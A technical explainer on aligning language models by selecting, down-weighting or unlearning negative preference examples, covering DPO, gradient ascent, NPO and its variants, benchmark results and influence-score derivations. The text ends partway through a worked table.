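# Data selection and unlearning methods for preference alignment of language models

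## Preference pairs, negative examples and what removing one can mean

Preference alignment is the further training of a language model to give responses people prefer. The model is first trained to predict internet text, which contains insults, errors and instructions for crime as well as useful material. To counter this, developers usually add good data by having people compare answers, then train the model towards the preferred ones. They can instead look for the examples that make the model worse, then drop them, give them less weight, correct their labels, or train the finished model to undo their effect. This is attractive partly because bad answers can be collected cheaply from user reports and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), whereas good ones often have to come from paid writers (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023, *Large Language Model Unlearning*).

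### How comparisons become training

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x with two responses, one that an annotator marked as chosen (y_w, the winner) and one marked as rejected (y_l, the loser). A pair records which response is better and leaves out by how much. To get numbers out of such comparisons, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rate sports teams from their results. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on their two rewards:

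P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The symbol σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. A reward model is a neural network that supplies these rewards. Developers often build it from a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. They train it to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs, so that it assigns high probability to the annotators' actual choices.

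With a reward model in hand, there is a number to raise. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives response y to prompt x. The alignment score J(θ) is the expected reward: draw prompts, let the model answer, average the rewards. Raising J alone invites trouble, because a reward model is only accurate on text similar to what it saw in training, and the language model can drift off to strange text that happens to score well. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

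maximize J(θ) − β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they part, and β sets the price of parting. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, first write J with this penalty inside it and then keep only the reward, since their unlearning method already has a penalty for moving the parameters. (Their algorithm, Unlearning to Align or U2A, selects and weights the examples to unlearn.)

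The traditional way to maximize this objective is a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. It works, but the developer has to fit a reward model first and then keep sampling from the language model throughout training.

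Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way around both chores in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. The penalized objective has an exact solution: the best model gives each response the probability π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, as it runs over every possible response. But solve the same equation for the reward and it becomes

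r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

and the Bradley-Terry formula only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that the two models can supply. Call the remaining difference the margin:

m = β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

The DPO loss is then the average of −log σ(m) over the preference pairs. The margin m is positive when the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one more than it did at the start of training. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The strength of the push is proportional to σ(−m), so it is strong when the margin is negative and fades as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

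DPO already uses bad responses, but always alongside a good one. A negative example is a prompt with only the response the model should not give.

### Datasets and measures

Three datasets supply most of the examples in this line of work. Feng and colleagues use SafeRLHF to make models less harmful, UltraFeedback to make them more useful, and HaluEval to reduce hallucination (stating false things as fact). They describe UltraFeedback's negative responses as well annotated and SafeRLHF's as noisier. But *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier reports of mislabelled pairs in UltraFeedback-binarized, a widely used version with two responses per prompt. Whether a pair is labelled correctly strongly affects what removing it will do.

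The simplest measure of alignment is the reward-model score, the average reward of a model's answers. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. A score of −18 is therefore not bad in itself, and scores from different reward models cannot be compared.

Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another model, prefers the evaluated model's answer to a fixed baseline's. Gao and colleagues, for instance, use the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline. The length-controlled win rate corrects for answer length, so that a model doesn't score higher just for writing more.

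Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer, and it depends heavily on who or what judges the answers. Feng and colleagues report four versions of ASR, which range from 0.148 to 0.971 for the same model, a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned on SafeRLHF. One version relies on a list of stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If it follows the common convention of counting any reply without such a phrase as a successful attack, it counts a blank reply as harmful.

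Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Fluent text usually has low perplexity, so high perplexity is a rough sign that a model has lost its ability to write. It can miss such a model, though, because a text that repeats one word over and over can also score low.

### One pair, five operations

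Suppose a preference dataset contains a pair with the prompt "How do I get into my neighbour's house while she is away?" One response declines and suggests ringing the neighbour. The other explains how to force the back door, and a careless annotator has marked it as chosen. Suppose also that a model trained with DPO on this dataset explains the break-in in 20 answers out of 100, and that the same training without the pair gives 12. The rate without the pair isn't zero because the model had already been trained on plenty of text about locks and crowbars, and other pairs may also encourage such answers. A developer who wants to remove the pair can do five different things.

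| Operation | What the developer does | Break-in guides per 100 answers | What the model answers instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Deletes the pair, then trains | 12 | Whatever the other data favour |
| Down-weighting | Trains with the pair at reduced weight | Probably between 12 and 20 | Whatever the other data favour |
| Label switching | Marks the refusal as chosen, then trains | Below 12 | The refusal, more often |
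| Unlearning toward the retrained model | Adjusts the finished model to match one trained without the pair | 12 | Whatever the other data favour |
| Suppression | Trains the finished model to make the guide improbable | As few as the developer pushes for | Nothing specified: perhaps a refusal, perhaps gibberish |

Filtering and down-weighting both multiply the pair's term in the DPO loss by a weight w. Training is ordinary at w = 1, filtering sets w = 0, and down-weighting uses a value in between. Gao and colleagues filter by dropping the pairs that are hardest for the model before DPO training begins. Both operations remove or reduce the pressure in favour of the break-in guide without adding any against it.

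Here the label matters more than the content. If the annotator had correctly marked the refusal as chosen, DPO would have used the pair to make the break-in guide less likely. Filtering out the pair because of the guide's content would then make the guide more likely, and switching the labels would make it more likely still. In ordinary fine-tuning data, by contrast, the model learns to imitate every response it sees, and there is no second response to switch with. Feng and colleagues fine-tune a model on a mixture of good and bad responses in this way, then try to make it unlearn the bad ones.

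Label switching turns the margin m into −m. This differs from giving the pair a weight of −1 in how the push against the guide changes during training. With a weight of −1, the push has strength σ(−m), which rises towards its maximum as m falls. With switched labels, the strength is σ(m), which fades once the model ranks the refusal above the guide. Two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and its bounded relative, negative preference optimization (NPO), differ in a similar way. Switching also makes the refusal more likely, so the model has something to answer with.

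Swapping the labels of a preference pair helps only if the original label was wrong. Gao and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small preference dataset. Training on the hardest pairs had hurt the model, so they swapped the labels of the hardest 40%, which might have been annotation errors. The drop in performance remained. Leaving difficult pairs out did help, which suggests that most of them were correctly labelled but still harmful to train on, at least for a model of that size.

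### Matching the retrained model, or going past it

The remaining two operations start from a finished model, and most of the confusion is here, because researchers call both of them unlearning.

The older meaning of unlearning comes from privacy law. When people withdraw their data, the developer should end up with the model that would have existed without it, preferably without a full retraining. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", defines this formally. D is the training data and F is the forget set, the examples to remove. Training involves chance (the random starting values, the order of the examples), so it yields a distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact when its distribution of results equals the one from retraining on D without F. It is approximate when some stated distance between the two distributions stays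 below a tolerance τ. The definition leaves the choice of distance open but requires the comparison to be with retraining.

The retrained model in the example still explains the break-in 12 times out of 100, so by this standard a perfectly unlearned model must do the same. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls this operation "untraining" and explains that it can remove only the extra probability that came from training on the example. Here that is 20 − 12 = 8 answers in 100. If an example made no difference to the model, on its own prompt or on others, the correct procedure is to leave the model alone. This outcome is sensible for a user's deleted emails but of little use for burglary instructions.

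Suppression, as Yao and colleagues describe it, aims to make the model's output on a harmful prompt as different as possible from the unwanted response. They say explicitly that they are not trying to match a retrained model. A negative example doesn't show what a good answer looks like, so the method leaves open what the model will output instead. In one trial, they trained the small model OPT-1.3B on harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. After about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent, it answered the harmful prompts shown in the paper with only whitespace. They accept this result, arguing that a developer short of money should stop the damaging answers first and that nonsense does less harm than usable harmful instructions.

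The results of Feng and colleagues show how far apart the two targets can be in practice. Their Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on SafeRLHF with the bad responses included, had an attack success rate of 0.848 on the test they call ASR-Answer. Retraining without the forget set lowered the rate to 0.740, while gradient ascent on examples that U2A had selected and weighted lowered it to 0.162. That is far too low to match the retrained model, but lowering the rate is the goal of alignment, and Feng and colleagues themselves conclude that retraining is not the best one can do for preferences. Plain gradient ascent on all the negative examples only lowered the rate to 0.829, so knowing which algorithm was used is not enough to predict the result.

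That may be why papers label the same method differently. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output probabilities, while *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, treats gradient ascent as the typical method for real removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) defines removal as targeting the influence of training data on a model's parameters, and suppression as targeting a trained model's outputs. It seems safest to classify a method by what its users compare it with. If they measure success by reward or attack success rate and don't require the result to stay near the retrained model, they are doing suppression. This is nearly always the case in work on unlearning for alignment.

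Triantafillou and colleagues would add another target. A developer who unlearns the break-in guide presumably wants to remove burglary advice in general, and the forget set holds only a sample of it. The natural comparison is therefore a model trained without any examples of burglary advice. They reserve the word "unlearning" for this broader goal. By that standard, going below 12 in 100 might not be an overshoot. But making one wording less likely doesn't guarantee much about the others. They cite other researchers' finding that after gradient ascent or NPO, a model can stop producing the exact text in the forget set and still produce paraphrases of it. For example, it might stop suggesting a crowbar at the back door but still suggest an iron bar at the rear entrance.

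The forget set need not come from the model's own training data. Yao and colleagues allow harmful prompts that the model never saw in training and responses that it never wrote, as long as they represent the behaviour to be removed. Triantafillou and colleagues note that this may often be the case for large pretrained models, whose training data outside researchers can neither control nor inspect. Under the privacy definition, perfect unlearning then means doing nothing, because removing examples that were never in D leaves D unchanged, and the retrained model has the same distribution as the original. Any effect such a forget set has on the model's answers therefore comes from suppression.

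## Unlearning negative examples as a way to align a model

Yao and colleagues argue for aligning a model by suppression alone. They claim that negative examples are cheaper to collect than good answers, and that lowering the probability of these examples stops the behaviour they illustrate. They also claim that stopping harmful answers matters more than producing good ones, at least for a developer with little money, and that the procedure takes about as much compute as light fine-tuning. All four claims are plausible, but each needs a qualification, and Yao and colleagues' own first trials raised problems for the claim about lowering probability.

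### The price of a good answer

Yao and colleagues point out that developers can collect bad answers from user reports and red teams, and can automate much of the search by prompting a model that has had no safety training.

But good answers needn't come from people either. Developers now often have one model write candidate responses and another pick the better one. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) already used a fully synthetic preference dataset of this kind, with about 14,000 pairs. For harmful prompts, a good answer can take even less work. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues trained a model to answer every harmful prompt with "I can't assist it.", which somebody only has to write once.

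One argument for using negative examples is that easily obtained positive examples may not be good. Duan and colleagues examined the responses that people had marked as chosen in HH, a dataset of human comparisons. Many were barely less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were toxic. A model trained on such pairs learns harmful behavior from the chosen responses. They argue that having a model grade the responses also adds noise. They think people can spot a bad answer more readily than a good one, so they keep the human-marked negatives and discard the positives.

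This seems a better argument than the one from cost, because it still holds when generating text is nearly free. It has limits, though, because imperfect positive examples can still reduce harm. When Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, only on the chosen responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, its score on their harmfulness measure fell from 1.36 to −0.35. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell, from 38.6 to 33.2.

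### Gradient ascent and its two safeguards

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss −log π_θ(y|x) on each training response. Gradient ascent (GA) adjusts them in the opposite direction, which is the same as minimizing

L_GA(θ) = average over the forget set of log π_θ(y|x)

Yao and colleagues chose gradient ascent because it directly lowers the probability of harmful words, whereas training on good answers does so only by raising the probability of other words. They also thought that large language models have enough spare capacity to tolerate an operation that would ruin a small classifier.

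Their full method adds two safeguards. Each training step changes the parameters according to three losses, with weights ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ that the developer sets:

θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_fgt − ε₂∇L_rdn − ε₃∇L_nor

L_fgt is the gradient-ascent loss on the harmful examples. Yao and colleagues compute it only on the answer, because including the prompt worked much worse.

The random-mismatch loss, L_rdn, pairs each harmful prompt with unrelated answers from a normal dataset and trains the model on those pairs in the ordinary way. The answers don't fit the prompt, but they are grammatical, so the model still trains on coherent sentences. The mismatch can also help when gradient ascent stalls. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the harmful answer, h the gradient of the loss on the random answer, and λ the step size. Gradient ascent alone raises the harmful answer's loss by about λ‖g‖². With the mismatch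 loss added, the rise is about λ(‖g‖² − g·h). If g has length 0.01, the first term is only 0.0001λ, but a random answer whose gradient has length 1 and points opposite to g adds 0.01λ, a hundred times as much. If that gradient points the same way as g, it subtracts 0.01λ instead. Yao and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee that enough random answers will have gradients pointing away from g.

L_nor preserves the rest of the model's behavior. It measures the KL divergence, on normal prompts, between the next-word probabilities of the original model and those of the model in training. The original model comes first in the divergence, so the penalty is large wherever the original gave a word a reasonably high probability and the new model no longer does.

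GradDiff, a simpler related method, replaces this term with ordinary training on a retain set. Yao and colleagues tried ordinary training on normal data and found that it didn't preserve normal behaviour well. The format of the normal data also mattered. If the harmful examples are question-answer pairs and the normal ones are passages from books, the model can learn to misbehave on anything that looks like a question.

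### What happened to OPT-1.3B

Yao and colleagues first ran gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B without the safeguards. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful examples had risen to around 60. Their formula adds up the loss over the words of an answer, so this corresponds to a probability of e⁻⁶⁰, or roughly 10⁻²⁶, for a harmful answer. But the model still replied to harmful prompts with insults and other abusive text. It stopped only at about 1,000 batches, when its replies to those prompts had become blank or nonsensical. By then it also answered normal questions with false statements or by repeating a formatting label.

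Harmful answers probably persist after the loss rises because the loss measures only one recorded answer, while the behaviour includes every other harmful answer to the same prompt. Even when the probability of the recorded answer falls to 10⁻²⁶, similar answers may remain likely. Yao and colleagues concluded that unlearning has to continue for three to five times as many batches after the loss has risen sharply. Lowering the probability does eventually stop the behaviour, but this may be because the model has lost the ability to write.

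The safeguards helped with normal prompts. All the unlearning runs in the comparison below include the KL term. Each rate was measured on 200 harmful prompts held out from unlearning, and a moderation model classified the answers as harmful or not.

| Training of OPT-1.3B | Harmful answers | Share of distinct tokens in the answers | Reward on normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
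| Gradient ascent | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| Gradient ascent and random mismatch | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| Gradient ascent and stock refusal | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on good answers | 38% | 0.81 | −2.92 |
| Fine-tuning, reward model and PPO | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |

The fall from 53% to 3% on unseen prompts means that the effect spread beyond the examples in the forget set. Llama 2 7B showed a similar fall, from 51.5% to 1%. But the judge counts a blank answer as harmless, and a distinct-token share of 0.10 indicates almost entirely repetitive text. The random-mismatch run has a reasonable share of distinct tokens, but Yao and colleagues describe its answers as also mostly whitespace or nonsense. Its 7% differs from PPO's 7.5% by one answer in 200.

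Training on the stock refusal reduced harmful output as well as gradient ascent did, and it gave the model a readable response. A developer who wants refusals therefore seems to have little reason to leave the refusal out, although including it means the method no longer uses only negative examples.

### When a blank answer is good enough

Yao and colleagues defend blank outputs by arguing that a user who gets hundreds of decent answers and a single appalling one may lose trust and never come back.

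The argument depends on the model giving blank answers only to harmful questions. Whitespace is an acceptable response to a dangerous question, but not to a worried parent asking which household chemicals are poisonous. Silence can also do harm, as when someone asks about self-harm. Yao and colleagues suggest that developers automatically detect nonsense and replace it with a fixed refusal. This spares users the gibberish, but the parent still gets no answer.

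When Yao and colleagues unlearned false answers from HaluEval in OPT-1.3B, the share of false answers to unseen questions from the same dataset fell from 60% to 9%. But the share of distinct tokens in the model's answers was only 0.012, so it had mostly stopped answering rather than learned the facts. It still answered questions from TruthfulQA, the normal dataset, because, as Yao and colleagues explain, HaluEval's deliberately misleading questions look different from TruthfulQA's. In real use, nobody sorts misleading and straightforward questions into two datasets beforehand, and a model that has learned to stop answering one style of question may well do the same with straightforward questions in that style.

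### What the low cost leaves out

Unlearning with OPT-1.3B needed 1,000 batches of two examples each, and Yao and colleagues estimate that it took about 2% of the computing time of the full pipeline with PPO.

But this is only what a successful run takes. Developers must also find the learning rate, the weights of the losses and, above all, the moment to stop. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, followed gradient ascent step by step on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget question-answer pairs about invented authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, the result was best at the sixth step and then declined drastically. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the stopping time from one task to the next. Even a dozen failed runs of this size are practical if developers have a dependable way to recognize the successful one, but the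 results with OPT-1.3B showed that the loss on the forget set isn't dependable. A loss that slows down by itself would be better.

### Negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent doesn't slow down as a token becomes less likely. The network's last layer gives every possible next token a score, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. For a token with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that token's own score is 1 − p, which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.999 at p = 0.001. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model has almost stopped using. Because the model uses the same parameters to write everything else, these updates eventually ruin its other text.

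Zhang and colleagues derived their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), from DPO. The DPO margin m has one term for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. A negative example has no chosen response, so they drop the first term, which leaves m = −β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. This is equivalent to pretending that the chosen response's probability never changes. Write ρ = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for the current probability of the bad response as a fraction of its starting value. The DPO loss −log σ(m) then becomes −log σ(−β log ρ). Multiplying by 2/β and averaging over the forget set gives the NPO loss:

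L_NPO(θ) = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β log ρ) = (2/β) · average of log(1 + ρ^β)

The two forms are equal because σ(−β log ρ) = 1/(1 + ρ^β). Since ρ^β is never negative, the loss can't fall below zero, whereas log π_θ(y|x) has no floor at all. Differentiating the second form gives

∇L_NPO = average of W · ∇log π_θ(y|x), with W = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

The factor ∇log π_θ(y|x) is the gradient used in gradient ascent, so NPO is gradient ascent scaled by W. At the start ρ = 1, so W = 1 for any β. As the bad response becomes less likely, ρ and W shrink towards zero, which reduces the size of the update.

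The parameter β determines how early W starts to slow unlearning as ρ falls. When β is close to zero, ρ^β is close to 1 for any ρ, so W stays at about 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The loss also reduces to the gradient ascent loss, up to constants. For small β, ρ^β ≈ 1 + β log ρ, so log(1 + ρ^β) ≈ log 2 + (β/2) log ρ, and multiplying by 2/β gives (2/β) log 2 + log ρ. Since log ρ = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and both (2/β) log 2 and log π_ref(y|x) are constant during training, only log π_θ(y|x) affects the gradient.

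Suppose that β = 1 and that a full-strength step lowers the log-probability of a bad answer by 0.1. Gradient ascent takes every step at full strength, while NPO multiplies each step by the current value of W.

| Steps | Probability left under gradient ascent, as a fraction of the start | Probability left under NPO | NPO's weight W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/22,000 | 1/18 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴³ | about 1/200 | 0.01 |
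| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | about 1/2,000 | 0.001 |

With ten times as many steps, NPO makes the answer only about ten times rarer, whereas gradient ascent multiplies the exponent in the answer's probability by ten. With β = 0.1, W would slow NPO's updates much less: it would still be 0.86 when the answer's probability had fallen to 1/18 of its starting value. Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of the contrast between the two methods for logistic regression, under some conditions on the data. The parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Because the parameters keep drifting under NPO, it could still do damage given enough steps.

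They tested NPO with Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, where success means resembling a model retrained without the forgotten authors. A statistical test compares the outputs of the two models, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. When 5% of the authors had to be forgotten, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with training on the retain set passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. With more weight on the retain set, this combination also worked at 50% and 90%. Up to a point, the extra weight also improved forgetting, perhaps because it preserved the style of the answers while the facts disappeared.

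When asked about an author it had been trained to forget, the model wrote fluent sentences with wrong facts. This is a success by the retraining standard, since a model that had never read about the author would also have to guess. But a developer who was unlearning false statements to align a model would consider it a failure, because the new answers are also false.

### Where the probability goes

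Duan and colleagues also tried dropping the chosen response from DPO. This gave them the same expression as Zhang and colleagues' NPO, apart from the factor in front, but they rejected it because they expected it to destroy the model's abilities. The two positions are partly compatible, since NPO still leads to collapse, though much more slowly than gradient ascent, and Duan and colleagues wanted something in the loss that would preserve the model's abilities.

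Their solution, distributional dispreference optimization (D²O), uses the model's own responses in place of the missing chosen answers. At intervals during training, the model generates several responses to each prompt, partly under moral instructions that keep the early ones from being too harmful. The loss then treats the average over these responses as chosen and the human-marked bad answer as rejected. Averaging reduces the effect of any single harmful response. Duan and colleagues used Alpaca and 14,016 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and they report less harmful and more informative answers than those of strong baselines. Although all the human labels are negative, the training still uses positive examples written by the model. This rather supports the objection that good answers have become easy to obtain.

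Without such positive examples, the freed probability shifts to other responses. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) cites an earlier analysis of a single update, which found that the probability moves to whatever alternatives the model already favours. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting model. Unlearning its first choice may be enough to align it if its second choice is a polite refusal, but if the second choice is a differently worded insult, the model will produce that instead, as OPT-1.3B did after 200 batches.

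To see whether this direction persists over a whole training run, Wang and colleagues took the final model's answers to held-out prompts and checked whether each earlier update had made those answers more likely. With NPO on Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the updates did so at every checkpoint they examined, so negative examples alone steered the model steadily towards one set of answers. The test does not measure whether those answers were good, because a model moving steadily towards gibberish would get the same result.

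Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and measured the effects of the chosen and rejected responses separately. On prompts like those in training, the chosen responses had most of the influence on the model's answers, and the rejected ones had no clear effect of this kind. On related prompts from another dataset, the rejected responses at first pushed the model away from its final answers and only later towards them. DPO's good results are therefore weak evidence that training on negative examples alone works.

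### Variants without a reference model

Work since NPO has mostly tried to improve the brake. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object that NPO measures progress against the reference model, which may know some forget examples by heart and others hardly at all. NPO starts with W = 1 for both kinds and pushes both away from where they began, even if one was already improbable. Their variant, SimNPO, leaves out the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token:

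L_SimNPO(θ) = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−(β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and γ is an extra margin that users often set to zero. Suppose the typical per-token probability is 0.9 in one response and 0.1 in another. With β = 1 and γ = 0, SimNPO's first step gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.18 (before dividing by length), so most of the weight goes to the response with the higher per-token probability.

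But NPO also used the reference model to measure how far the model had moved from the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO, which has no reference model, often drift away from the original and lose much of their usefulness, even with a retain loss.

*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the comparison but replaces each token's reference probability with 1 − p, where p is the current model's own probability for that token. Each token's weight is then β p^β / [p^β + (1 − p)^β], which equals p when β = 1. With β = 2, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 1.98 and one with probability 0.1 gets 0.02, so tokens the model is confident about receive nearly all of the unlearning update. Not having to keep a frozen second model in memory lowers peak memory use by about 12% compared with NPO.

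They tested this on Zephyr 7B, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, without any retain data:

| Method | Hazardous biology (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 25.3 |
| NPO | 62.7 | 56.9 |
| SimNPO | 27.1 | 47.4 |
| CALIBURN | 28.4 | 51.4 |

Gradient ascent brought both scores down to about the level of guessing. NPO preserved general knowledge mainly because it removed almost nothing. CALIBURN had the best trade-off of the four methods, though it still lowered MMLU by nearly seven points. On a different task, making Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget Harry Potter, adding a KL term on retain data reduced the loss in MMLU from about eight points to one without weakening the forgetting, so a retain set is still useful. These experiments all test the removal of knowledge, and the results may not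 apply to changing a model's behavior.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) make a broader comparison in *Learning What to Forget*. They tuned every method by automated search and had a language model judge the answers to paraphrased questions. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for TOFU and Phi-3-Mini for RWKU, a benchmark about forgetting real public figures. In the table, "forgotten" is the percentage fall in the judge's score on the forget set, and "lost" is the percentage fall on material the model should have kept.

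| Method | TOFU: forgotten | TOFU: lost | RWKU: forgotten | RWKU: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 39.7 | 17.3 | 81.9 | 36.7 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 51.8 | 29.7 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 81.4 | 22.7 |

On TOFU, the methods rank in the order the theory predicts. On RWKU, they don't, because GradDiff forgot far more than NPO and lost slightly less performance. Yüce and colleagues ran each final evaluation only once, so small gaps mean little, but the gap in forgetting is large. They also found that several older methods did markedly better with careful tuning than earlier papers had reported, which may explain part of the disagreement about SimNPO. Even when a method scores well, further training on just a few of the forgotten examples can bring back the unlearned behaviour.

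Alternating token-weighted unlearning (ATWU) is based on the observation that most words in a bad answer aren't bad. Unlearning "the" and "is" along with the harmful content damages the model's grammar. ATWU therefore trains a small scorer, which reads the model's internal state at each token and gives the token a weight between 0 and 1. Training alternates between the model and the scorer. A token gets a high weight if the model can unlearn it without getting worse on the retain set.

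ATWU also uses a bounded forget loss, p^β log p, which is lowest at p = e^(−1/β). With β = 0.2, it stops lowering a token's probability at about 0.7%. To measure how much this bound contributes, Yüce and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct ready-made labels for the tokens that carried the information to be forgotten. With these labels, the difference between forgotten and lost on TOFU was 39.5 points using plain gradient ascent as the forget loss and 86.2 using the bounded loss. A similarly bounded loss applied to every token, without labels, reached 41.5. The labels thus did little for gradient ascent but more than doubled the result when the loss was bounded.

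## Measuring what one example contributes to alignment

NPO, ATWU and similar methods lower the probability of whatever examples a developer supplies, so the developer still has to choose the examples. Knowing how much the alignment score J would change without each one helps the developer choose well.

### The effect of a single example

Let D be the training data and θ_D the parameters of the model trained on it. The leave-one-out effect of an example z on J is

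J(θ_{D∖z}) − J(θ_D)

where θ_{D∖z} are the parameters after retraining on everything except z. A positive value means that the model is better aligned without z. The corresponding effect for unlearning compares the finished model before and after it unlearns z:

J(θ(ω)) − J(θ(0))

The unlearning weight ω sets how hard the developer pushes against the example, and θ(0) is the untouched model.

Measuring the leave-one-out effect takes one retraining per example, which is infeasible for large language models, as *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of attribution methods, points out. The effect is also hard to detect because two training runs on identical data give slightly different values of J. Suppose that J typically varies by 0.1 from run to run and that one example changes it by 0.001. A developer would need about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it just to bring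 the standard error down to the size of the effect. Unlearning one example takes far less compute than retraining, but Feng and colleagues found that it hardly changed the model's parameters, so they tested groups of examples instead.

### Deriving the influence score

An influence score estimates the effect using only the finished model. The method comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. It treats removal as gradually reducing the example's weight in the training loss to zero, and calculates how fast J changes at the start of that reduction.

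Write ℓ_i for the training loss on example i and N for the number of examples. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimize

(1/N) Σ_j ℓ_j(θ) + ε ℓ_i(θ)

With ε = 0 this is ordinary training, and with ε = −1/N example i drops out. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

(1/N) Σ_j ∇ℓ_j(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ_i(θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε must also be zero. At ε = 0 that gives

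H θ′(0) + ∇ℓ_i = 0, and therefore θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

H is the Hessian of the average training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. The step relies on the implicit function theorem, which gives the rate at which a solution moves without solving the problem again. By the chain rule, J changes at the rate ∇Jᵀθ′(0). Moving ε from 0 to −1/N then gives

J(θ_{D∖i}) − J(θ_D) ≈ (1/N) ∇Jᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters. Removing one example barely changes the parameters in directions where the training loss curves steeply, but it can change them a lot in directions where the loss is flat.

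Feng and colleagues apply the same steps to unlearning. Their θ(ω) minimizes

ω log π_θ(y|x) + λ‖θ − θ*‖²

where θ* are the finished model's parameters and λ is the price of moving away from them. Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating with respect to ω gives

[ω ∇² log π_θ(y|x) + 2λI] θ′(ω) + ∇log π_θ(y|x) = 0

At ω = 0 the second derivatives disappear, which leaves θ′(0) = −∇log π_θ(y|x)/(2λ), and so

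change in J ≈ −(ω/2λ) ∇J · ∇log π_θ(y|x)

Feng and colleagues write the factor as ω/2 because their proof leaves λ out of the objective. This is equivalent to setting λ = 1, as they did in their experiments.

The training loss does not appear in this formula because only the penalty limits how far the model moves, and it does so equally in all directions. This makes the score much easier to compute, since it takes only two gradients and their inner product. The leave-one-out version assumes that training has reached a minimum. This score needs no such assumption, because with ω = 0, θ* minimizes the penalty exactly, however early the developer stopped training.

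### Three negative examples

Take a model with two parameters, and let λ = 1 and ∇J = (1, −2). J therefore rises when the first parameter increases or the second decreases. The developer has three negative examples, A, B and C.

| Example | Gradient of its log-likelihood | Inner product with ∇J | Estimated change in J at ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
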